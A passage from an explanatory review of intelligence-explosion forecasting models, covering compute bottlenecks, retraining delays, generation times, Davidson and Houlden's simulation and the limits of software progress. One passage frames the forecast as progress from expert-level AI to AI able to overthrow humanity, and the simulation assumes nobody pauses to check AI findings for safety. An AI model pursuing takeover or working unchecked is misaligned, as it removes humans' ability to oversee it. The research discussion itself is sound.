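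Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gives his judgement some support. Its respondents thought a company of top researchers would progress about six times as fast as one of average researchers. If they are right, a ceiling of 3 is much too low. But most of Forethought's interviewees expected the time needed for experiments to be the main constraint.

Finally, Davidson objected to the form of the formula, in which a shortage of one input holds everything back. There may be several ways to improve AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, giving models better tools or having them generate their own training data, and only one has to work with few chips. This is a good reason to expect progress to continue at first, but an explosion would last only if such methods kept working through many doublings.

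Overall, he gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute for training would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He called these numbers very tentative and said his earlier work with Houlden, which set σ at 1, had probably been slightly too optimistic.

### Can small experiments find big improvements?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing went into developing each of 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have made half of these discoveries with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2. For the innovations that used significant resources, the computing required doubled every year.

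This supports Davidson's view of small experiments, but Barnett's count treats every innovation as equally important. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that a few innovations mattered far more than the rest. In small language models, with at most 29 million weights, most innovations saved less than half the computing, and all those tested improved efficiency less than tenfold together.

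Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the effects at the scale of 2023's training runs, about 10²² FLOP. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains, measured in orders of magnitude. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Transformers' advantage over LSTMs was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a better one, and the researchers extrapolated it to 352-fold for the 2023 runs. A revised version of the paper lowers the total gain since 2012 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold.

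If a developer trains ever larger versions of the same modern transformer design, the design's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year without any new discovery. With a fixed supply of chips, such gains would end. Researchers could also miss good ideas, since a method that helps only in large training runs may look worthless in a small experiment.

The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and stopped at innovations from 2023, before reasoning models. And the history may not show what researchers would do if they couldn't get more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers may have found methods that favour large training runs because they expected to run them. With a fixed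 number of chips, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as many university researchers already do.

### Shortages of people and data

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities to get the loop's strength. A shortage of any important input can weaken a link, so acceleration could begin and then stop.

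People would remain a bottleneck if AI could do most research tasks but lacked the judgement for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, whereas returns to human labour fell much more slowly. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

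Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research has similarly quick feedback, but biology often needs slow, expensive laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that AI's ability to improve algorithms will accelerate before its broader abilities do.

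They also roughly estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year. On those assumptions, each extra point on the index would have to raise research output by 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a model about 16 points ahead of one from early 2025, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues thought even this was probably an overestimate, but they also thought the effect of each point was growing. A shortage of chips for experiments would work against that growth.

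### Measuring σ directly

Spending records can't determine the value of σ, because companies were changing their staff, chips and training runs at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of research labour too. A company could give many teams the same goal, such as training a model to a certain standard with less computing power, and then test their best ideas in a much larger training run.

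To estimate σ, the experiment would have to give teams very different numbers of chips. With w at 0.3, a team that lost half its chips would keep 77% of its output if σ were 0.5 and 81% if σ were 1, a difference that a realistic experiment could hardly detect. A team with a hundredth of its usual chips would keep 3% of its output if σ were 0.5, 15% if it were 0.83 and 25% if it were 1. In the formula, cutting chips by a factor of 100 creates the same imbalance between chips and labour as multiplying labour by 100, so a company could learn about a huge AI workforce by taking chips away from a small human team.

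Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the cost. A company could use AI labour in place of human labour, or it could ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Asking managers would help establish how much weight to give chips, but doublings are too small to reveal much about σ. AI labour is more promising, because a company can increase it a hundredfold without hiring anyone.

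Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal poll was a crude version of the chip-cutting test. They guessed from it that researchers at leading companies would work at 40% of their normal speed with a tenth of their usual computing power. If w is 0.3, the formula gives 37% for a σ of 0.67 and 45% for a σ of 0.83. Their guess therefore fits a σ in the upper part of the range economists use, but only if 0.3 is the right weight.

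### What if the number of chips keeps growing?

All these ceilings apply to a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's supply grows at that rate, its ceiling rises just as fast, so after a year a limit of 11 times today's pace becomes about 36 times.

Growth in the supply of chips would also keep software improving. Once only chips limit research, research effort grows as fast as the chip supply, and software's long-run growth rate is r times that. If r is 1.2, software efficiency eventually improves about fourfold a year, compared with the threefold that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent years. On this view, automation would produce a burst of rapid progress, followed by a pace only somewhat faster than today's. If useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest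 training runs, and those runs grow as fast as the chip supply, the number of such experiments wouldn't rise, though the larger runs would still produce more capable AI.

AI could also speed up the growth in chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish between AI designing better chips and AI-controlled robots building more of them. They estimate about a 65% chance that AI-designed chips could sustain accelerating progress without help from software, and about an 80% chance that chip production could, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories and robots. They also estimate that better chip technology could add about six orders of magnitude to effective compute before it reached physical limits, and that making more chips on Earth could add another five.

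These gains would take longer than improvements in software. Factories can begin making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent rates of growth they would need about a year to make as many chips as already exist. New factories take years to build. AI will probably also automate chip design later than software research, because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and the experiments require physical equipment. A shortage of chips might therefore interrupt an acceleration for a year or more without ending it.

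The current growth in chips is not guaranteed either. Cunningham and colleagues note that electricity, capital or the size of the economy could limit it, and that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. More capable AI could bring in the revenue to pay for more chips, but a company would still need somewhere to run them.

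## How much does the time needed to train each new system matter?

A company with plenty of chips would still have to wait for its new systems. When AI systems doing research discover a better training method, they don't become more capable until the company has trained, tested and deployed a new system using it. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months and the gap between major releases at one to two years. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs for leading language models had multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement, although the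 company's own researchers may get to use it sooner.

The standard growth law leaves out training time by assuming that better software speeds up research immediately. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time between one improvement in AI and the next improvement it helps to produce. He argues that growth can't reach infinity on any date unless this time shrinks towards zero.

### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

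Ord compares the feedback loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research a step could last months.

Suppose a quantity A grows by A² at each step. Starting from 10, it rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, so A grows faster than any exponential. But only finitely many steps can happen before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A never becomes infinite. If A instead grows continuously, with dA/dt = A², it goes from 10 to infinity in a tenth of a unit of time.

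Ord's A log A equation is an exception, because it has no steps but still never reaches infinity:

dA/dt = A log A

The proportional growth rate here is log A, so log A grows exponentially, and A(t) = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time and 25 million after two. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned from one another. Even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could prevent this kind of growth, so Ord would have considered the case little more than a curiosity. With a fixed generation time, however, it is the normal result whenever the gain per cycle rises more than in proportion to A.

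Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, all the doublings together would take four years. But if successive cycles took 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and improvement would never reach infinity. The size of each improvement matters much less, because if infinitely many cycles fit into four years, adding the same small amount in each one is enough to reach infinity.

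Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But this leaves the model unchanged, so he expects the gains to run out quickly. Improving pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, adds that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking new systems may take more resources over time.

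If the cycles do have a minimum length, Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through three phases. It would accelerate while automation shortens the cycles, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally slow as AI approaches some limit.

### How fast is growth with a delay?

Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, D, to the growth law. In their version, the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the best software so far, but the AI researchers are running on software from D months ago:

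dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) A(t − D)^λ

If we write B for A^β, this simplifies to dB/dt = βc B(t − D)^r. During any period of length D, the right-hand side depends only on values of B from before that period. Those values are all finite, so B can grow only by a finite amount in each period, however large r is.

If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in each period of length D. If D is three months and r is 1.386, the central value from Chan and colleagues, the logarithm grows by a factor of 1.386⁴, or about 3.7, each year. At that rate, software would go from 1,000 times better than at the start to about 100 billion times better than at the start in one year.

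Growth is much slower at first. If software initially improves fast enough to double in 4.5 months, it becomes about five times better in the first year and about 50 times better than at the start by the end of the second. The logarithm of that improvement grows only about 2.5-fold in the second year.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar speed limit in a different model. It defines a reproduction number as the boost that a small improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. But even if research is extremely fast, the effects of these improvements can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each delay. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the limit is fourfold growth a year. More researchers or chips can bring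 growth closer to this limit, but raising it requires a shorter delay or stronger feedback.

Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect immediately. A better tool for AI researchers, for example, might take effect immediately or almost immediately. Ord objects that such quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they probably couldn't sustain an explosion by themselves.

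### Can developers shorten the wait?

Eth and Davidson expected training time to delay an explosion but probably not to prevent one. Developers can use better software to shorten training as well as to make models more capable. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model.

The length of a training run is also partly a business decision. A company weighs the benefit of finishing early against the price of computing and how quickly it expects that price to fall. If progress were fast enough to make a model out of date within weeks, the company would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs. So far, runs have been getting longer.

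In his note on retraining, Davidson estimated how much the need to shorten training runs would slow acceleration. Without retraining, he thought software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. It therefore needs about six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. For example, if one doubling were enough without retraining, the company would need two with it.

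This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while runs are still long. At first, software improves about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives his estimates of how long software would take to reach infinity. These estimates are useful only for comparison.

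| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concluded that an explosion was unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs already took a month or less, or improvements that need no retraining were large. He called the note rough. Its spreadsheet has no minimum training time, so software can still reach infinity in it, while in Li and colleagues' model it can't. Both of his methods also assume that a company can complete the same training in less time by doing more of it in parallel. If some steps must happen in sequence, retraining would slow progress more than he estimated.

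Other improvements don't require a new model. Developers can change a model's instructions, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further for particular purposes, which usually takes much less time than pretraining. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. They also cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of a given quality had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, mostly because of better software.

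By 2026, developers were using several of these methods, including agents that rely on tools and models that reason for longer. Ord credits much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning after pretraining, on problems whose answers a computer can check. As this later training grows longer and more important, it becomes less of a quick alternative to pretraining. Eth and Davidson's more radical suggestions, such as designing AI systems directly without any training, remain speculative. They also admit that the faster routes may all work only briefly, and that it may be impossible to keep r above 1 while making each training run shorter than the last.

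### How much could happen in a year?

Davidson's forecast of less than a year requires only enough progress to take AI from expert-level research to the ability to overthrow humanity, not infinite growth. The table uses Li and colleagues' delayed equation to calculate how much software would improve in twelve months, with r at 1.386 and β at 1.01. The first column of results starts at a pace that would double software in 4.5 months, and the second at a pace that would double it in eleven days, which is the pace implied by Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up of 8.

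| Delay before better software helps research | Starting pace: doubling in 4.5 months | Starting pace: doubling in 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26-fold | Infinite after six weeks |
| 3 months | 4.8-fold | 7,600-fold |
| 6 months | 3.5-fold | 180-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |

A three-month delay removes most of the first year's acceleration with the slower start, but with the faster start software still improves thousands of times over. Even in the bottom row, where no better AI joins the research all year, the original AI workforce makes software 23 times better. The initial speed-up therefore matters at least as much as the length of the cycle. These figures assume that a shortage of chips for experiments doesn't slow the research further, and they don't show how much improvement a takeover would require.

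Burtsev's scenarios also include a very fast transition with a fixed delay. He places AGI at 50% and superintelligence at 80% of the way from today's AI to the limit of current methods. With a six-month delay and very strong feedback, going from AGI to superintelligence takes 0.45 years, less than the delay itself, because AI from the months before AGI is already speeding up research. With weaker feedback, the same step takes 2.7, 12 or 53 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of growth, without direct measurements, so the 0.45-year result shows that a fast transition is possible with a fixed delay, not that it is likely.

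Ord gives a simpler reason not to be much reassured by the delay. If automation made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade, even if progress never accelerated again.

### Would the date become clearer as it approached?

Li and colleagues also studied a version of the growth law without a delay, in which improvements arrive at random times. Even an observer who knows r and the current pace exactly can't precisely predict the date of the explosion in this version. The uncertainty shrinks in days as the date approaches, but not as a proportion of the time left.

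Suppose each improvement doubles the quality of the software and r is 1.386. The expected time left until the explosion is then always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 times. When software is doubling every 4.5 months, the explosion is probably between 10 and 32 months away. When it is doubling every two weeks, the range is 4 to 14 weeks. Smaller improvements average out, which makes the date easier to predict. If each makes software only 1% better, the range for a 4.5-month doubling time narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months.

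Not knowing r adds much more uncertainty. Li and colleagues took a published 90% interval for r, from about 0.7 to 2.1, and considered only values above 1. The median time to the explosion was 17 months, but there was a 15% chance it would take more than five years.

This makes it risky to wait for a clear warning. In the example with doubling-sized improvements, a government that needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time has to start while software still takes at least 5.6 months to double, so a starting doubling time of 4.5 months would already be too short. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, so that outsiders can see whether the cycles are getting shorter.

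## How many years of progress would fit into one year?

If software began to double every eleven days, progress could slow again within months, or software could improve enormously first. In his 2023 report, Davidson expected AGI to become superintelligence in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed the process, but he gave only a short argument for this. Two years later, Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate how much software would improve, and how fast, before it reached its limits.

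### The argument from 2023

AI software was already doubling about once a year with only people doing the research. Davidson reasoned that by the time a company trained AGI, it could run enough copies to increase the labour going into software research more than tenfold. The copies would be better than people at some things, wouldn't need sleep or leisure, and might think much faster. He concluded that the first doubling after AGI would probably take a month or less.

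Ten times the labour wouldn't be enough for software to double in a month, because it would have to improve twelve times as fast as before. With the penalty Davidson used for researchers working in parallel (a λ of 0.7), this would take about 35 times as much labour. He expected developers to have enough computing power to run far more AI copies than that, so his conclusion still follows from his assumptions. With Kannegieter's λ of 0.1, it would take about 60 billion times as much labour.

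Davidson thought it more likely than not that progress would keep accelerating after the first doubling, until AI's total cognitive output had grown by several orders of magnitude. He also expected the supply of computing power to be growing very quickly, because weaker AI would already have spent years helping to design chips and speed up chip factories.

Davidson listed several obstacles that could prevent this. Software improvements might have become much harder to find. Research might have to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. If AGI took less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, developers might not have enough chips to run many copies. Chip research could run into similar difficulties. If companies were slow to adopt weaker AI, AGI might also arrive before AI had done much to improve chips. Davidson still expected superintelligence within a year, but he didn't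 calculate how much delay each obstacle would cause. He also didn't estimate how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, so a fast first doubling isn't enough to establish when superintelligence would arrive.

### How the simulation works

Davidson and Houlden measure progress from the point when AI takes over all the research at one company. Each researcher is replaced by 30 AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person. They assume that from then on, nobody pauses the work to understand what the AIs have found, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks.

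The number of chips also stays fixed. A real company would probably keep buying more, so this makes the results conservative, but it isolates the feedback loop that can move fastest. As Chan and colleagues point out, better software can be used in research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years. Davidson has since guessed that tripling the number of chips would make the later stages of an explosion two or three times as fast. But by then software would be approaching its limits, so a year that would have brought ten years of progress might bring eleven.

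The user supplies four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of more researchers in parallel (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the number of researchers doubles, the pace of progress is multiplied by 2^p. Davidson and Houlden multiply their λ of 0.6 by their α of 0.5, the importance of thinking relative to experiments, to get a p of 0.3. They adjust r for experiments in the same way.

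The program then repeats three steps:

1. Software doubles, and the clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
2. The program multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the next doubling is quicker.
3. r falls by a fixed amount, which is its starting value divided by the number of doublings between the start and the limits of software.

The growth law alone would let software improve forever. In this model, r shrinks to zero as software reaches its limits. Progress slows once r is below 1, which usually happens long before software reaches those limits.

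The program measures progress in doublings, but Davidson and Houlden report it in years of progress at the recent pace. They started with Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight or nine months, and shortened this period to six months to include improvements made after initial training. They then shortened it to three months because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones, and they judged each doubling of training efficiency to be as useful as two doublings of the number of copies.

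At that rate, software doubles four times in an ordinary year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growing computing power, so software alone would have to double eight times to match a full year of progress. Effective compute for AI development has grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase and six years a millionfold.

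### A run with the median values

With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes three eighths of a month, or 11.4 days. The exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the second doubling takes 11.4 × 2^(−0.05), or 11.0 days. The limits are 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings, so r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each doubling.

| Doublings completed | Day | r | Time for the next doubling |
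|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
| 10 | 100 | 1.06 | 8.9 days |
| 15 | 144 | 1.00 | 8.6 days |
| 20 | 187 | 0.93 | 8.9 days |
| 30 | 287 | 0.79 | 12 days |
| 35 | 357 | 0.72 | 17 days |
| 40 | 458 | 0.65 | 27 days |

Software doubles a little over 35 times in the first year, which is about 4.4 years of progress, or a 25,000-fold increase in effective compute. The pace is surprisingly steady for an intelligence explosion. It is never more than a third faster than when the AIs took over the research, and by the end of the year it is slower. If software had kept doubling every 11.4 days, as it did at the start, it would have doubled 32 times, which is four years of progress. So almost all of the extra progress in this run comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback loop mainly keeps the pace from falling sooner.

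The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculated depended on a higher r that never fell, and on a much higher λ.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They also tried two other versions of the model.

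| Version | 3 years of progress in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in one year | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With time for retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| AI takes over gradually | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

In almost three quarters of the main runs that fitted three years of progress into one year, that progress took four months or less. A government that expected to have most of a year to react would often be wrong.

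In the retraining version, the company spends some of its software gains on shorter training runs, as in Davidson's note on retraining. The results barely change, because the company can also let its training runs get longer again as progress slows, which makes the slowdown more gradual. Like the note, this version has no minimum training time.

The gradual version begins before full automation. AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress at first, and its contribution grows over five years. The results are more extreme because Davidson and Houlden also raised the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits to 14 years, to reflect the earlier starting point. A gradual start alone might make the explosion milder, since weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements, and Davidson has said that this version would produce a slower takeoff with the original inputs.

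Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to trust the exact percentages. They put more faith in the rougher conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and could be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Thirty years of progress in one year would require effective compute to grow by 30 orders of magnitude, far more than they think better software could provide.

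### What would a million-fold gain buy?

It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to the first ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. In the simulation, AI that already matched human experts at AI research would improve by a similar amount.

For a more concrete picture, Davidson and Houlden borrow a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt suggests that, once AIs match top experts, a developer could use each tenfold increase in effective compute to run three times as many copies, make each one 1.25 times as fast, and improve its rank within a profession by a factor of 20. That improvement in rank is like going from the 2,000th best software engineer in the world to the 100th. An AI that already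 matches the best engineer in the world can still improve on this scale, by becoming as good as the best engineer on 20 Earths.

A million-fold gain, or six tenfold increases, gives roughly 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast and about 100 million times better in rank. Davidson and Houlden apply this to 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. The result is 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking 120 times as fast as people. The gap between each of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

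The factor of three depends on treating a typical technical employee at a leading AI company as the 1,000th best in the world. The best is then three tenfold steps in rank above the typical employee. A 100-million-fold improvement is eight tenfold steps, or 2.7 times that gap.

Greenblatt thinks rank understates progress far beyond the human range, so he prefers to measure ability in standard deviations, which describe how widely people in a profession vary. On exams that people also take, GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5, and he estimates that it used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Later OpenAI models improved by about one standard deviation from one model to the next in programming contests and a mathematics competition. He estimates from such comparisons that ability rises by 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. At that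 rate, a million-fold increase would take AIs from slightly below the best people to about six standard deviations above them. In a profession of two million, the best person is only about five standard deviations above the median.

This is a long extrapolation from exam scores, and Greenblatt described his essay as speculative and confusing. He also noted that extra ability may have little value in some fields. For example, an AI could be far better than any person at predicting the weather and still make only slightly more accurate forecasts.

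The example is also more optimistic than the simulation's median run. A million-fold gain is six years of progress, and the chance of fitting that much into a year is between 17% and 56% in the simulation. Greenblatt's median was also a million-fold gain in the first year, but he counted it as five years of progress because he thought effective compute was growing about 15-fold a year. The 4.4 years of progress in the median run would bring about 130 times as many copies, each 2.7 times as fast, with an improvement of roughly five standard deviations. If that is enough for superintelligence, the median run supports Davidson's 2023 forecast of less than a year, but if superintelligence takes the full six years of progress, the same run reaches it in about 2.2 years.

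### How far away are the limits?

Software must eventually stop improving, because no algorithm will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. To estimate how far it could improve, Davidson and Houlden compared the compute needed to train AI with the compute a person uses to learn. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. They assumed that AI able to automate research would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which makes people 10,000 times more efficient. Since both figures are uncertain, they put the gap at between 100 and 1 million times.

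Davidson and Houlden then added four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. The largest of these improvements comes from giving the learner more data. A 2022 DeepMind study suggested training a language model on about 20 tokens for each of its weights. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections, but it receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years if it takes in one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a better balance between size and data would give equal performance with 10 to 100,000 times less computation. They acknowledged that brains might follow a completely different rule.

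The estimates for the other gains rely more on judgement. A human AI researcher spends at most a third of each day learning things relevant to the job, and learning full time would give a factor of 3 to 10. Better teaching material might give a factor of 3 to 300, and fundamental improvements to how the brain learns another 3 to 30. Multiplying all the upper estimates gives 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduced this to ten because the total seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Together with the gap between AI and people, this gives their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

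Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives a similar figure, about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes a larger training run, of 10²⁹ FLOP, but takes its estimate of the room for improvement beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, so the agreement adds little support. It also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before software reaches any physical limit.

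One critic asked why better teaching material couldn't be worth a factor of 3,000 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had asked knowledgeable people to guess, and that their guesses contained some information. But he accepted that the true uncertainty was much greater than the simulation's range.

Lukas Finnveden, whose benchmark comparisons Davidson had used in 2023, also thought that the top of the range might be too low. Davidson and Houlden had been sceptical of very large gains because Epoch AI's historical data contained no clear example much larger than a hundredfold, which was how much the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 improved over three years. Finnveden pointed out that such data measure how much less computation developers need to reproduce an old level of ability, and that there may be much more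 room to get greater ability from a fixed amount of computation. He also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

Davidson agreed that this weakened his case for a low limit, and reran the simulation with the top of the range raised by six orders of magnitude. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose by about ten percentage points. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

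### Which input matters most?

With every input at its median, the run produces 4.4 years of progress in its first year. The table shows how much it produces when one input moves to the bottom or top of its range and the others stay at their medians.

| Input changed | Years of progress at the low value | Years of progress at the high value |
|---|---|---|
| r at the start (0.4 or 3.6) | 1.0 | 11 |
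| Initial speed-up (2 or 32) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits (6 or 16 years) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p (0.15 or 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

r has the largest effect, followed by the initial speed-up. At the lowest r, the company makes only about as much progress as in an ordinary year, because the burst from automation soon fades and it has no new chips. At the highest r, it makes ten years of progress in about twelve weeks and reaches the limits of software before the year is over.

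The distance to the limits matters much more when r is high. With r at 3.6, almost all the available progress happens within the first year, whether that is 6, 11 or 16 years' worth. But with the median limits, the fastest doublings in that run take less than 20 minutes each. No company could train and test a new system that quickly, so including a realistic minimum training time would remove much of this progress.

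How r changes as software improves can matter as much as its starting value. Davidson and Houlden reduce it by the same amount at every doubling, and say that this could easily be wrong in either direction. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached its limits, the median run would fit all 11 years of progress into less than 11 months. If r fell twice as fast as they assume, the first year would bring only 3.2 years of progress. Returns might fall early because further improvements require huge experiments that the company can't run, or they might not fall until software is close to its limits.

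Better data could narrow the range for r, but the known errors in existing estimates bias r in both directions. Epoch AI thinks some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, which would make their estimates of r too low. It also thinks they overlooked methods that work well only in large training runs, which would make their estimates too high when the number of chips is fixed. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. In his simulations, an explosion never happens when efficiency progress is in the slowest fifth of the range, and happens 85% of the time when it is in the fastest fifth.

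Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r also depends on how much they assume smarter researchers speed up progress. Davidson found after publication that their inputs implied that ten times the effective training compute would make researchers' progress about four times as fast. A separate calculation, based partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of AI company staff, gave only 2.2 times. If the lower figure is right, Davidson and Houlden overestimated r, and progress would slow down sooner. But the survey compared human researchers with one another, and an AI better than any of them might find important ideas that no person could.

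## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

Davidson chose the inputs to his 2023 model when AI did almost none of the work of AI research. An early 2025 re-run of the model replaced two of those inputs with newer estimates, which moved the predicted date of full automation about ten years earlier.

The first change was faster growth in effective compute. Epoch AI had found that each year developers were using four to five times as much computation to train leading models, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Effective compute was therefore growing about 12-fold a year (1.1 orders of magnitude), compared with about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) in the original model. At the faster rate, training runs would cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude in less than four years instead of ten, even without help from AI.

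The re-run's second change was to estimate the compute needed for full automation from what AI could already do. It assumed that the best models of late 2024 had taken about 10²⁷ effective FLOP to train and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, a guess from a range of 1% to 10%. In Davidson's model, AI that can do every task needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. The gap from 2.5% is a little over five orders of magnitude, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

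| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The re-run's final estimate was about 2030, the average of scenarios that ranged from 2026 to 2035. These scenarios allowed for growth to slow as training runs became too expensive. In the central scenario, AI could automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027.

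### What share of the work does AI do?

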